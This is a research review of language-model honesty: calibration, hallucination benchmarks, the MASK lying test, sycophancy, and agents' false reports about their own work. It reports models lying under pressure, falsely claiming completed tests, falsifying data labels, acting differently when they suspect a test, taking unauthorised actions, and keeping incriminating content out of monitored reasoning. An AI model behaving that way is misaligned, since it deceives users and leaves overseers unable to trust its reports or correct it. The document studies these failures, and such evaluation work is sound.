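On TriviaQA, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct put more than 80% of its answers in the top two confidence levels. A reasoning model from the same family used a wider range of levels and had an expected calibration error of 0.042, compared with 0.129 for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. Their accuracy was almost the same, so greater knowledge does not explain the improvement. On another set of factual questions, the reasoning model GLM-Z1 was 7 points less accurate than its non-reasoning counterpart but still had a lower calibration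 error and a higher AUROC.

Yoon and colleagues interrupted the reasoning at different points to track how a model's confidence changed within a single answer. In one example, the model always answered Cleisthenes, the Athenian reformer. Its confidence rose when it recalled that he had created the Council of 500, fell when it considered Pericles, and rose again when it rejected Pericles. In general, calibration improved as reasoning models wrote more, but ordinary assistants showed no clear improvement.

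Removing the steps in which a model considered alternatives or corrected itself made calibration much worse. Ordinary assistants became better calibrated when shown examples of such reasoning. This suggests that the benefit comes from considering alternatives before stating a confidence level, and that a model can get this benefit without special training.

Qwen3 allows a more direct comparison because users can switch its reasoning on or off. Its published calibration error on TriviaQA was 0.207 with reasoning off and 0.063 with it on. But in the tables, Qwen3 with reasoning has exactly the same scores as QwQ, a separate model, so one set was probably copied by mistake. This puts six of the 36 comparisons in doubt, but the result does not depend on them.

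Yoon and colleagues' findings can be reconciled with those of Yao and colleagues, who reported worse calibration in models that had learned to reason only from examples. A reasoning model can be better calibrated than an assistant but worse calibrated than the base model. Yao and colleagues measured agreement among ten answers and compared many of the reasoning models with base models, which are often well calibrated by that measure. Yoon and colleagues measured stated confidence and compared reasoning models with assistants, which tend to overstate it.

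The improvement also does not make the models cautious. Even the better-calibrated Qwen model rarely stated a confidence below 55%. Damani and colleagues found that ordinary reinforcement learning left a model expressing certainty in every answer, so reasoning does not guarantee useful confidence estimates.

### Newer models with reasoning on and off

Switching reasoning on and off in a finished model separates the effect of writing out steps from the effect of training. *HalluWorld* (2026) made this comparison with two models from that year, using artificial worlds whose facts are fully specified. GPT-5.5 hallucinated at a rate of 4.8% with reasoning off and 4.8% to 5.0% with it on. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate was 7.2% with reasoning off and 7.7% to 8.1% with it on.

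Those overall differences are small, but on questions about cause and effect, Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate rose from 19.7% without reasoning to 27.1% at the highest setting, while GPT-5.5's hardly changed. *HalluWorld* supplies the facts about its worlds, so the results may not apply to questions a model must answer from memory.

On AA-Omniscience, which does test memory, reasoning halved the number of wrong answers from GPT-5.1, but GPT-5.2 gave more wrong answers at higher reasoning effort. On the long answers in *HalluHard*, reasoning slightly lowered GPT-5.2's error rate. Current models therefore show no consistent tendency to invent more when they reason.

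Models from 2025 did worse when researchers asked about things that do not exist. For *PhantomBench*, Jung and Gonen (2026) created more than 60,000 names and terms, such as "entermolecule chemistry", by recombining parts of real ones, and kept only those absent from a very large collection of text. An answer counted as a hallucination if it treated the invented name or term as real. In many cases, reasoning models hallucinated more often than smaller general-purpose models did.

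Differences between models and in how a question is worded can matter more than reasoning. Among six widely used open models in Jung and Gonen's main test, the hallucination rate ranged from 7.3% for Llama 3.1 8B to 73.3% for Gemma 3 12B. The average rate was 16.2% when the question asked whether something existed and 33.4% when it asked what the term meant, which assumes the thing exists and encourages the model to describe it.

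### A lasting trend, a training fault or an effect of the tests

The choice of test explains part of the disagreement. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) concluded that reasoning models improve on complex tasks but can hallucinate more on simpler ones that need little reasoning. *More Thinking, Less Seeing?* (2025) found the same weakness in perception tests of eight models that read images. A developer that tested only mathematics would miss this problem, and a test that counted only right answers would have shown o3 improving on o1.

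But the tests did not create the problem. Song and colleagues used the same questions before and after training, and found that models stopped declining to answer them. Kirichenko and colleagues found that models also declined less often after the reinforcement learning stage of Tülu 3. These results, along with the recovery after unanswerable problems were added to training, make the training recipe the best-supported explanation. OpenAI has not published o3's training data or rewards, so the evidence for applying this explanation to o3 comes from experiments with much smaller open models.

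Later reasoning models are also evidence against a lasting trend toward more invention. OpenAI's gpt-5-thinking-mini declined to answer about half of the SimpleQA questions, whereas o4-mini had declined almost none, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro declined far more often than Gemini 3 Pro on AA-Omniscience. Developers can therefore train a reasoning model to admit ignorance.

A year after OpenAI reported the problem with o3, GPT-5.5 still rarely declined to answer AA-Omniscience questions when it did not know the answer.

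## Saying what the model does not believe: tests under pressure

GPT-5.5 gave fewer wrong answers than GPT-5 on AA-Omniscience, but this does not mean that it is more honest. Factual tests score lies and honest errors alike, and a model that learns more facts may remain just as ready to contradict them when given a reason to. To detect dishonesty, researchers have to compare a model's answers when it has a reason to lie with its answers when it has none.

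### How MASK tests for lies

Ren and colleagues designed the MASK benchmark to make this comparison. They define a lie as a statement that the speaker believes is false and intends someone to accept as true. The benchmark has 1,500 items, 1,000 of them public. Each item centres on an easily checked proposition. Most items have both neutral questions about the proposition and a pressure prompt, which gives the model a reason to state something false without telling it to lie. People wrote the pressure prompts because automatically generated ones were poor and too similar to one another.

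The test has three steps:

1. The researchers put a neutral question to the model three times. If the proposition is a yes-or-no matter, they also ask two questions about related details. If the answers agree, they count as the model's belief. If the answers conflict, or the model does not know, the researchers record no belief.
2. They give the model the pressure prompt separately.
3. A grading model works out what each response implies about the proposition, and a program compares the response under pressure with the belief.

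One proposition concerns whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. The true rate was 11.4%. Suppose, as an invented example, that the pressure prompt is a request for a press statement on behalf of a politician who claims to have almost ended poverty. The table shows how MASK would classify some possible responses.

| Neutral answers | Press statement | Honesty | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
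| Always above 5% | More than a tenth of Americans were poor | Honest | Accurate |
| Always above 5% | Fewer than 5% of Americans were poor | Lie | Accurate |
| Always above 5% | Some people say poverty has nearly gone | Evasive | Accurate |
| Always below 5% | Fewer than 5% of Americans were poor | Honest | Inaccurate |
| Sometimes above, sometimes below | Fewer than 5% of Americans were poor | No belief, so not a lie | No clear belief |

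The same false press statement appears in three cases, but it is a lie in only one. MASK measures accuracy from the model's answers to neutral prompts, so a model can be accurate and dishonest on the same item.

Other items ask a model to continue a draft that contains falsehoods, to invent statistics or to defend a false statement it has already made. Some put the facts in the system prompt, the instructions a company gives a model before a conversation begins, and encourage the model to tell the user something different. The system-prompt items need no neutral questions because the prompt supplies the facts.

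Ren and colleagues labelled 150 examples by hand and agreed with the automated process on 86.4% of them, so differences of a few points between models may not be real.

### More computing power, but no more honesty

The next table shows some of the 2025 results. The fourth column covers the remaining cases, in which the model was neither clearly honest nor clearly lying. The last column, calculated from the second and third, is the share of lies when those cases are excluded.

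| Model | Honest | Lied | Evaded or had no belief | Accuracy | Lies among clear cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 47.6% | 26.6% | 25.8% | 82.2% | 36% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 21.6% | 28.0% | 50.4% | 72.1% | 56% |
| GPT-4o | 21.8% | 44.5% | 33.7% | 78.6% | 67% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 20.8% | 53.5% | 25.7% | 71.6% | 72% |
| Grok 2 | 14.2% | 63.0% | 22.8% | 72.5% | 82% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13.9% | 13.1% | 73.0% | 23.0% | 49% |

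Every model was clearly honest in fewer than half of the cases. These figures come from one run of each pressure prompt. When the researchers ran each prompt ten times and counted a case as a lie if the model lied in any run, GPT-4o's lying rate rose from 44.5% to 63.0%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's from 26.6% to 42.1%.

Ren and colleagues then compared 27 models by training compute, the total amount of calculation used to train each one. They used a rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings match exactly, −1 if one is the reverse of the other and 0 if they are unrelated. Compute had a correlation of 0.87 with accuracy and −0.60 with the honesty score, so models trained with more compute tended to be more accurate but less honest.

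The honesty score is 100% minus the share of lies, which favors models that seldom have a stable belief to contradict. This is why the small Llama 3.2 1B scores 86.9% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet only 73.4%. The negative correlation between compute and honesty became weaker when the researchers left out cases without a belief, and disappeared when they also ran each prompt ten times. The results are therefore good evidence that more compute did not make models more honest, but weak evidence that it made them less honest.

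Differences within the Llama 3.1 family also suggest that size is not decisive. The 405B model lied in 28.0% of cases and the 70B model in 43.5%. Ren and colleagues think that design decisions and later training probably account for high honesty scores. An instruction to be honest and truthful also raised the score of Llama 2 7B by 12.2% and that of Llama 2 13B by 8.8%, but both still lied.

### Claude's scores since 2025

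Anthropic now runs MASK on its own models before release. Its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview shows the results in a chart, and *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an online summary of the card, lists the percentages. Mashable's *Anthropic says Claude Opus 4.7 has a 92% honesty rate, less sycophancy* (2026) gives the figure for a later model.

| Model | Honesty score | Items | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
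| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 66.6% | All 1,500 | Ren and colleagues |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73.4% | All 1,500 | Ren and colleagues |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5 | 95.4% | Public only | *Honesty & Hallucinations* |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.1% | Public only | *Honesty & Hallucinations* |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.3% | Public only | *Honesty & Hallucinations* |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 95.4% | Public only | *Honesty & Hallucinations* |
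| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7% | Public only | Mashable |

The change of items is unlikely to explain a rise as large as the 22 points from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.5, though Anthropic may also have used a different grader. Scores have gone up and down since then. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, reports that Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than the Claude models released since Mythos Preview.

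That card used 904 public items. With about that many items, chance could move a score of 95% by roughly 1.4 points either way and a score of 90% by about 2 points. The drop from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 is therefore probably real, but the difference between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 may not be.

The public items have been available since March 2025, so developers could have trained on them or on similar tasks. Ren and colleagues kept 500 items private to detect this, but Anthropic states that it used only the public set. Anthropic also describes greater honesty as a core aim of Claude's training, and a model that has practised resisting this kind of pressure may do better on MASK than in unfamiliar situations. The lower scores of Opus 4.6 and Mythos 5.1 are some evidence that the models had not simply memorised the items. Comparing scores on the public and private items would be a much better check.

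Anthropic traced the lower score of Mythos 5.1 to system prompts. The model was more willing to write that the moon landing was faked or that aliens built the pyramids when the system prompt steered it toward such claims. In its reasoning, it recognised that the claim was false but went along with the prompt, partly because it judged the response "low-harm". Lack of knowledge cannot explain this, because the model had a higher net score on closed-book factual questions than every other Claude model except Mythos 5.

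In an automated audit reported in the same system card, however, Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 less sycophantic and somewhat more honest than its earlier models, based on about 4,100 investigations of each model. The audit's measures of deception and sycophancy count only unprompted behaviour, whereas MASK applies pressure, so a model can improve on one and get worse on the other. Anthropic has an interest in both results, and it uses Claude models to judge the conversations in its audits.

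Anthropic's false-premise test shows the same kind of contradiction under much milder pressure. Anthropic first asks a model whether a made-up thing exists, then asks how people typically apply it. A model counts as dishonest if it says the thing doesn't exist but answers the second question as if it did. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, Mythos Preview was honest in 80.0% of cases, Opus 4.6 in 76.0% and Haiku 4.5 in 56.7%. Haiku 4.5 had matched Mythos Preview on MASK, so a high MASK score does not ensure that a model will correct a user's mistaken assumption. Anthropic had made this test harder because earlier models did too well on it, so these percentages are not comparable with those in its older system cards.

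### What a neutral answer shows about belief

MASK depends on treating a model's answer to a neutral prompt as its belief. Some people doubt that language models have beliefs. Ren and colleagues reply that a model that places the Eiffel Tower in Paris when asked directly also uses that fact in related tasks, and that larger models pass the study's consistency checks more often. Under their definition, a system without beliefs could not lie, so they exclude cases with unstable answers and claim only that in the remaining cases the model contradicts a position it otherwise holds.

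The MASK paper also tested this interpretation on GPT-4o. After each response to a pressure prompt, the researchers took the model out of its assigned role and asked about what it had just stated. Its replies matched MASK's classification for 83.6% of the responses that MASK had marked as honest or as lies. This supports the method, but a model might recognise a statement as false afterwards without having registered that while writing it. Mythos 5.1's reasoning is better evidence because it identified the claim as false before the model gave its answer.

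A second difficulty is that a pressure prompt may change what the model believes. If the prompt mentions new research, the model may have good reason to change its answer. Ren and colleagues therefore left out prompts with claims of new evidence, and tried to ask about years covered by the models' training data.

Neither precaution would catch a model that gave the same falsehood in both conditions. MASK would record the falsehood as the model's belief and mark the model as honest but inaccurate. Christiano and colleagues raised this problem in "Eliciting latent knowledge". MASK can underestimate dishonesty because its scores count only falsehoods that a model drops when the pressure is gone.

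### Instructions, role-play and lying

Another objection is that a model under instruction may be playing a part. An actor who recites a false line on stage is not lying, because nobody expects the audience to believe it. Ren and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by excluding obvious role-play, fiction and silly requests, such as asking the model to say that the moon is made of cheese. They chose situations with real consequences, such as grant proposals and press statements. But they assumed that these situations supplied an intention to mislead, and did not check for one in each response.

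Their reply works best for items in which the model misleads the user it is talking to. If a system prompt contains the facts and the model tells a customer something else, the customer has no way of knowing that the model is playing a part. The reply works less well for items in which the user requests disinformation. Many people would call this helping someone else to lie, because the user may know that the text is false, and the deception happens only if other people read and believe it.

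A single MASK score combines both kinds of behaviour. Ren and colleagues found that, averaged across models, no type of prompt accounted for a disproportionate share of the lies, so the main result does not depend on the disinformation items. But the distinction could matter for Mythos 5.1. A company might use a system prompt to make the model play a conspiracy theorist for a comedy programme, or to make it give false answers to people who sincerely ask about the moon landing. The model's text could be the same in both cases, but only the second would deceive the user.

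### When the user disagrees

In ordinary conversation, the pressure often comes from a user who has a different opinion. A sycophantic model gives one answer to a neutral question and another to a user who disagrees. This is not necessarily dishonest, even though it looks that way, because the user's opinion is also information, and the model may have changed its answer because of it.

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, argue that researchers overemphasize the wish for approval when explaining sycophancy. They gave GPT-5.6 Terra, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 multiple-choice questions that the models had answered correctly, and added a claim supporting a plausible wrong option. The models adopted the wrong option much more often when the claim came from an apparently credible source than when it came from the user. They also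 followed a source more often when its stated record of accuracy was better. When the user and a more credible source supported different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually chose the source's.

The researchers also varied whether the user would see the answer and could respond, or only an independent grader would see it. The user's false claim had about the same effect in both conditions, although separate checks showed that the models understood the difference. A model that gave in only to please the user should have kept its original answer when the user would not see it. The result is good evidence against deliberate flattery in this setting, but training could have produced a habit of agreeing regardless of who reads the answer.

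### Where sycophancy appears in training

Researchers have often blamed preference tuning for sycophancy, because people tend to give higher ratings to answers that agree with them. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested this explanation by measuring sycophancy in 13 versions of open models from five lines of development, each starting with a base model. Most of the models had 7 or 8 billion parameters. In one condition, the user made a claim such as "I think the answer is B" before asking the question. In the other, the user objected after the model answered.

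Counting how often an answer changes can be misleading, because models differ in how strongly they favour their original answers. Yao and colleagues therefore measured two quantities:

Lead = ln(probability of the model's own answer ÷ probability of the suggested answer)

Push = lead without the claim − lead with the claim

The suggested answer can win only if the push is at least as large as the original lead. Suppose one model gives its own answer a probability of 60% and the suggested answer 20%, a lead of ln 3, or about 1.1. Another gives them 96% and 1%, a lead of about 4.6. The same push of 2 would change the first model's answer but not the second's.

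Post-training made the top answer's lead over the second-ranked answer about 2 to 20 times as large, usually with only a small change in accuracy. Post-trained models therefore often changed their answers less than their base models did, even when the claim pushed them at least as hard. This apparent resistance comes from the kind of overconfidence that other researchers have measured in such models, and it also makes wrong answers harder to correct.

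Claims in the prompt already swayed the answers of every base model. A professor's opinion had more influence than a stranger's who is almost always wrong, and further training barely changed the ranking of sources. Yao and colleagues made ten comparisons between types of claim on each of four question sets, and the difference had the same direction in a base model and its finished version in 196 of 200 cases. Merely mentioning option B had between half and all of the effect of a professor's endorsement, so some of the effect is not trust in a source.

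Giving up an answer in conversation followed a different pattern. When the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the three base models that could be tested mostly kept their correct answers. Every model with further training gave up correct answers more often than its base model did, at every level of certainty. The models with further training abandoned more than half of the correct answers they were least certain of, and between 6% and 52% of those they were most certain of.

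When the user named another answer, the models abandoned between 61% and 100% of their correct answers. OLMo 2, an open model, gave up all of its firmest answers. A model that was weighing evidence should give up a firm answer less readily than a weak one, so Yao and colleagues call this compliance. Qwen2.5 was an exception, giving up nearly all its weakest answers but only about a quarter of its firmest. This shows that further training does not have to make a model agree indiscriminately.

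The experiment does not show that preference tuning is the cause. In the Tülu 3 series, the behaviour was strongest after the model was trained to copy example answers, and preference tuning reduced it. In OLMo 2, it grew at both stages.

Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested a much larger set, 741 versions from 30 lines of development, and reached a partly different conclusion. They wrote the model's first answer themselves. In one item, someone puts peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly allergy, and the first answer is that this was wrong. The user then calls the act acceptable, asks "Are you sure?" or makes a neutral remark. Huang and Cai counted only the changes of answer beyond those that followed the neutral remark.

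In most lines of development, the models already followed the user's opinion and abandoned the planted answer before post-training, the stages that turn a base model into an assistant. Further training changed the tendency to give in to an opposing opinion by a median of 11 percentage points, up in some models and down in others. The studies therefore agree that base models defer to users' claims, but disagree about whether they also give up an earlier answer.

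The planted answers probably explain part of the disagreement. Yao and colleagues tested correct answers that the models had chosen themselves, while a model in the other study might be abandoning an answer it would not have given. One version of OLMo 3 dropped the planted answer 46% of the time even after a neutral remark. Moral judgements may also be easier to change than factual answers.

The boundary between base training and later stages is also unclear. In OLMo 3 7B, the effect of an opposing opinion rose from 24 to 59 percentage points within 2,000 training steps, when the developers added instruction data to the later part of base training. In Apertus 8B, the effect stayed low until the model learned from example answers, then rose from 10 to 27 points. These cases suggest models can learn to give in from examples of instructions and responses, before anyone rewards them for pleasing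 people. But K2-Horizon 3.7B gave in from the earliest version Huang and Cai tested, so this does not explain every case.

Average scores also don't show which answers a model will give up. Among models that had gone through both example training and preference tuning, the finished model usually gave in on the same questions as the preference-tuned version, but these had little relation to the questions on which the base model gave in. Two assistants built from the same base can therefore have similar scores but give in on different questions.

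### Why newer models have no single trend

Measurements of released models disagree even more. Queen and Zou found that praise for what the user prefers had grown stronger across releases, while Anthropic's audit found less sycophancy in Mythos 5.1 than in its predecessors. These results could both be right, because praise and factual agreement are different behaviours. The exact wording of the user's message also matters.

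Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, tested 11 models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on 240 moral questions. After a model answered, the user either stated the opposite opinion fairly confidently or mildly disputed the answer without offering another. The table shows how many percentage points each message added to the share of changed answers, compared with the same conversation without that message.

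| Model | User states the opposite opinion | User only disputes the answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | +38.1 | +4.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +25.5 | +4.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +13.1 | +21.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +2.9 | +15.2 |

Claude Sonnet 5 was much more sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6 by the first measure and much less so by the second. Across ten of the models, the average correlation between rankings from the two types of message was −0.01. Rankings from different versions of the same type agreed closely, with average correlations of 0.82 for opinions and 0.88 for disputes, so random variation does not explain the disagreement between the two types.

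The choice of questions also affects the scores. The effect of pressure was almost 40 points larger when a model's repeated answers were divided than when they all agreed, so a test with many clear-cut questions will make a model look more resistant than one with many difficult judgements. The format matters too, since a model that must answer yes or no may react differently from one that writes freely, especially when the user only disputes its answer.

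A model can be right to change its answer under pressure. On arithmetic problems, Huang and Zhang found that one model redid the calculation when pressed and corrected itself, while another abandoned correct answers without showing any new work. A test that counts only changed answers would not distinguish the two.

A low sycophancy score can also mean that a model is stubborn. Shapira and colleagues compared how often models adopted an answer from the user and from a source described as trustworthy. In half the cases, the suggested answer was correct and the model's original answer was wrong. Claude Opus 5 followed the user 21% of the time and the trustworthy source 27% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 78% and 98%. Opus 5 looks far less sycophantic, but it also rejected most of the corrections it had good reason to accept.

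Instructions intended to reduce sycophancy also made the models less willing to accept answers from reliable sources, even though the instructions mentioned only the user. The declines in sycophancy and in acceptance of reliable answers were closely correlated, at 0.87 for the four leading models.

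## False reports by models about their own work

MASK and the sycophancy tests measure what a model states about the world when it has a reason to state something else. A model working as an agent also makes statements about its own work. It uses tools, such as a search engine or a command line, to carry out a task in several steps, then writes a message describing what it did. That message may falsely claim that the agent ran tests, checked a source or finished a working program.

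An agent's claims about its own work have to be checked against the log of its actions and the files it changed, not an encyclopedia. People who hand over a task to save time may not look at either, and may then publish a faulty program or give the agent another task that builds on it. A model without tools can also make false claims of this kind, as o3 did when it falsely told Transluce's researchers that it had run programs. But a model with tools has far more work to report on, and its false reports are easier to believe.

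### Mistakes and contradictions

Suppose a user asks an agent to fix a bug and run the program's tests. The agent replies that every test passed, but no test ran. The table shows three ways this could happen.

| What the agent did | What its reasoning contains | Type of false report |
|---|---|---|
| Started the tests, which stopped without an error message | A conclusion that no errors means success | Mistake |
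| Found that the testing software was missing | A note that the tests could not run | Contradicted by its own reasoning |
| Never tried to run the tests | Nothing about the tests | Unclear |

The mistaken report is false but honest by the definitions of Evans and colleagues, because the agent states what it has concluded. The contradicted report is dishonest if the note in the reasoning reflects what the model believes. Comparing the final message with the log would show that all three reports are false but would not distinguish between them. A monitor that reads the reasoning could identify the contradiction but might miss the other two.

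OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) counts an answer as deceptive if it misrepresents the model's reasoning or the actions it took. This definition could include reports that are false by mistake, so a published "deception rate" does not necessarily measure lying.

### Why training can favour a false report

OpenAI suggested that models may learn some of this behaviour from deceptive text in the training data, and may also learn it during reinforcement learning, when a grader mistakenly rewards work that only looks finished.

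Suppose a task is impossible, and training gives 1 point for any result the grader accepts and 0 for admitting failure. If the grader catches a false claim of success with probability d, the claim earns 1 − d points on average. Even when the grader catches 95% of false claims, making one earns an average of 0.05 points, slightly more than admitting failure.

OpenAI therefore gave gpt-5-thinking, the reasoning version of GPT-5, tasks that were partly or entirely impossible and rewarded it for admitting this. If a grader catches a fraction d of false claims and awards 1 point only to those it misses, an admission worth h points earns more on average than a false claim when h is greater than 1 − d. With a grader that catches 60% of false claims, h must be above 0.4. But if the model could earn h by giving up on any task, it would gain by abandoning every task where its chance of success was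 below h. Song and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they trained models on too many unanswerable problems.

### GPT-5 and o3 on impossible tasks

OpenAI built its training tasks around situations in which earlier reasoning models had often been deceptive. Some were programming tasks with an obstacle the model could not remove, such as missing network access. In others, OpenAI disabled a tool, made it return error codes, or removed something essential from the user's request, such as the image a question was about.

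It then compared gpt-5-thinking with o3 in similar situations. For the test with missing images, the researchers deleted all the charts from CharXiv, a set of questions about scientific charts. They also ran AbstentionBench on both models.

| Test | Measure | o3 | gpt-5-thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing images | Deceptive answers | 87% | 9% |
| Broken browsing tools | Deceptive answers | 61% | 11% |
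| Programming tasks | Deceptive answers | 47% | 17% |
| AbstentionBench | Correct abstentions (higher is better) | 44% | 53% |

The fall on missing images is very large, but the training had included such requests. On AbstentionBench, which covers a much wider range of unanswerable questions, gpt-5-thinking still failed to decline 47% of the questions it should have declined. The model had probably learned to recognise particular obstacles better than missing information in general. The comparison is only suggestive, because declining a question and describing one's work truthfully are different skills.

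OpenAI grouped the programming tasks by 11 types of obstacle, and gpt-5-thinking was less deceptive than o3 on ten of them. This is some evidence that the improvement extended beyond one type of obstacle. gpt-5-thinking still misrepresented its work in about one in six of these tasks.

### The share of ordinary answers flagged as deceptive

OpenAI chose the impossible tasks to provoke false reports, so the results do not show how often users receive them. To estimate that, it ran an automated monitor on a large set of conversations representative of real use. The monitor read the models' reasoning and flagged about 4.8% of answers from o3 and 2.1% from a near-final version of gpt-5-thinking.

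OpenAI also tested the monitor on conversations that it had already classified. About 81% of the answers the monitor flagged were deceptive (its precision), and it found about 84% of the deceptive answers (its recall). If both figures also held in real use, the true rate for gpt-5-thinking would be:

2.1% × 0.81 ÷ 0.84 = about 2.0%

The monitor's precision may not hold, because false alarms make up a larger share of flags when real cases are rare. The same problem affects graders of summaries. If only 1% of the model's answers were deceptive, 60% of the flags would be wrong. The fall in the rate from o3 to gpt-5-thinking is more reliable than either model's rate, because OpenAI applied the same monitor to both.

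The flagged behaviours also vary widely in importance. OpenAI sorted them into categories, and gpt-5-thinking did better than o3 in all but one, which was deciding not to cite sources when the system prompt required them. In many of those cases, the model had no relevant source to cite.

A monitor of this kind depends on what the model writes in its reasoning. If an agent forgets that a test failed and reports success, the reasoning may contain no sign of the error. OpenAI also noted that models without readable reasoning may have the same problem, but that it is much harder to study in them. A falling rate of detected deception could therefore mean that a model deceives users less often, or that its reasoning shows less of it.

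### Asking for a separate confession

In December 2025, OpenAI researchers described another approach in *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*. After a model answers, the researchers ask it for a separate report, called a confession, on whether it followed its instructions and where it fell short. Training rewards the confession only for honesty, and its contents don't affect the score for the original answer.

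Rewarding the answer and the confession separately gives the model an incentive to confess. Suppose the grader mistakenly accepts a false claim of success and gives the answer 1 point. The model would lose that point by confessing if a single score covered everything, but with a separate score for the confession, it keeps the point and earns more.

The method still needs a way to judge the confession. The researchers assumed that the model would usually find it easier to tell the truth than to invent a consistent cover story, and their results gave this some support, especially for serious misbehaviour. They trained a version of GPT-5 to confess and tested it in unfamiliar situations, including some designed to provoke false claims and attempts to cheat a grader. When the model misbehaved in its answer, it often confessed, and training made its confessions modestly more honest.

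Confessions failed mainly when the model had not detected that it had done anything wrong. An agent that interprets a lack of output from the testing software as success will repeat in its confession that the tests passed. A confession can therefore expose a report that contradicts the model's own reasoning, but it offers much less protection against mistakes, including invented facts that the model treats as true. A confession also leaves the false answer in place, so a user benefits only if someone reads the confession or a program acts on it.

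### Mixed results from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.6

OpenAI changed its method for estimating deception in ordinary use, so the 2.1% for gpt-5-thinking is not comparable with later estimates. For the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), the company took users' conversations with GPT-5.2 Thinking, removed identifying details, and replaced the last reply in each with one from GPT-5.4 Thinking. It then labelled the new replies automatically. This method lets a developer look for problems before a release, but the conversations come from users of an older model.

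OpenAI also added two categories of misbehaviour, unnecessary requests for confirmation and the use of a calculator tool to avoid giving citations, both of which it had previously found in GPT-5.1 Thinking. It concluded that releasing GPT-5.4 was unlikely to cause a very significant increase in misbehaviour, which is a weaker claim than saying the new model was more truthful.

The same method gave higher rates for GPT-5.5 than for GPT-5.4 in some categories and lower rates in others, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026). Invented facts seemed more common, but OpenAI suspected that removing identifying details from the conversations had caused false alarms. It also found that rates in replies generated this way could differ from those in the same model's real replies.

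Apollo Research, which tests models for strategic deception, gave a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 an impossible programming task. The model falsely claimed to have completed the task in 29% of samples, compared with 7% for GPT-5.4 and 10% for GPT-5.3 Codex. GPT-5.5 did not deceive on Apollo's other tests of this type, so the result may reflect a specific weakness in reporting failed programming work.

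The 29% may not be directly comparable with earlier results for GPT-5. Apollo Research adopted a stricter definition of deception for the impossible programming task after the GPT-5 system card appeared, according to its *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*. Earlier rates may therefore count answers that the new definition excludes.

OpenAI also found that, on programming tasks from its own staff, GPT-5.5 acted as though existing work was its own more often than GPT-5.4 did. It was slightly worse in several other categories, but nearly all the problems were minor. Although GPT-5.5 was less truthful than GPT-5.4 about its own work on Apollo's task, its individual claims were more often correct in conversations that users had flagged for factual errors.

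GPT-5.6 does not seem to have reversed this. OpenAI found that, when programming, the model went beyond what the user intended more often than GPT-5.5 did. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, noted that the incidents OpenAI reported included a higher rate of attempts to deceive or get around restrictions. Neither finding includes a separate rate for false reports, and an agent can do more than the user wanted and still describe it accurately.

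### A large improvement in GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reported that in one test GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable GPT-5.6 model, made misleading statements about its programming work about four times as often as Astra when both used their maximum reasoning effort. These included false claims to have completed an action, checked a result or continued working in the background. In another test, the models needed a search tool that was unavailable, and Sol failed to mention this about ten times as often as Astra.

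These ratios do not show how common false reports remain, because a fall from 40% to 10% and one from 4% to 1% are both fourfold. OpenAI also chose programming tasks likely to provoke dishonesty. It ran both tests without the instructions its own products normally include to prevent such behaviour, so the rates in ordinary use should be lower. The comparison is with Sol, so it does not show whether Astra reports failed work more truthfully than GPT-5.4, which had a rate of 7% on Apollo's impossible task.

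Apollo tested Astra on a different task, so the results can't be compared directly with the 29% for GPT-5.5. In a simulated research project on the welfare of AI models, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17%), while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. The difference is too large to be due to chance, even with only 100 runs for Sol. When Apollo explained in the prompt that inaccurate data would cause harm, Astra produced no false labels in 20,000 runs. But in some follow-up conversations, it repeated a false claim to a person or failed to correct an earlier one.

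Apollo did not consider Astra's low rates substantial evidence about its general behaviour. In 50.6% of samples at maximum effort, Astra's reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test. At the next setting down, the figure was 41.1%, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would for a customer. Apollo also had only three days for its tests.

This problem affects OpenAI's simulation of ordinary work less. The company took 54,218 tasks that its staff had given to Codex, its programming agent, and had Sol and Astra each write the final reply. The share of tasks flagged for minor misbehaviour, which includes overstating confidence or success, fell from 19.5% with Sol to 13.6% with Astra. The categories that declined included deception and concealed uncertainty. These figures cover many kinds of misbehaviour, so they do not measure false reporting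 alone, but they suggest that the improvement extends beyond tasks designed to provoke lies.

Here, Astra's reasoning also mentioned being in a test more often than Sol's did, in 9.6% of tasks against 2.8%. When OpenAI excluded tasks where either model showed this awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. Most of the serious cases OpenAI describes involve unauthorised actions, not false reports, so this check is weaker evidence about truthfulness.

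The monitor may also have missed more of Astra's misbehaviour than of Sol's. It judged these tasks by reading the models' reasoning, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra is less likely than Sol to put incriminating information there. METR had warned in June that a sharp fall in bad behaviour could justify more concern, because later models might have become better at avoiding detection. The result from the broken search tool test is stronger evidence of improvement, because a grader needs only the final message to check whether the model mentioned the fault.

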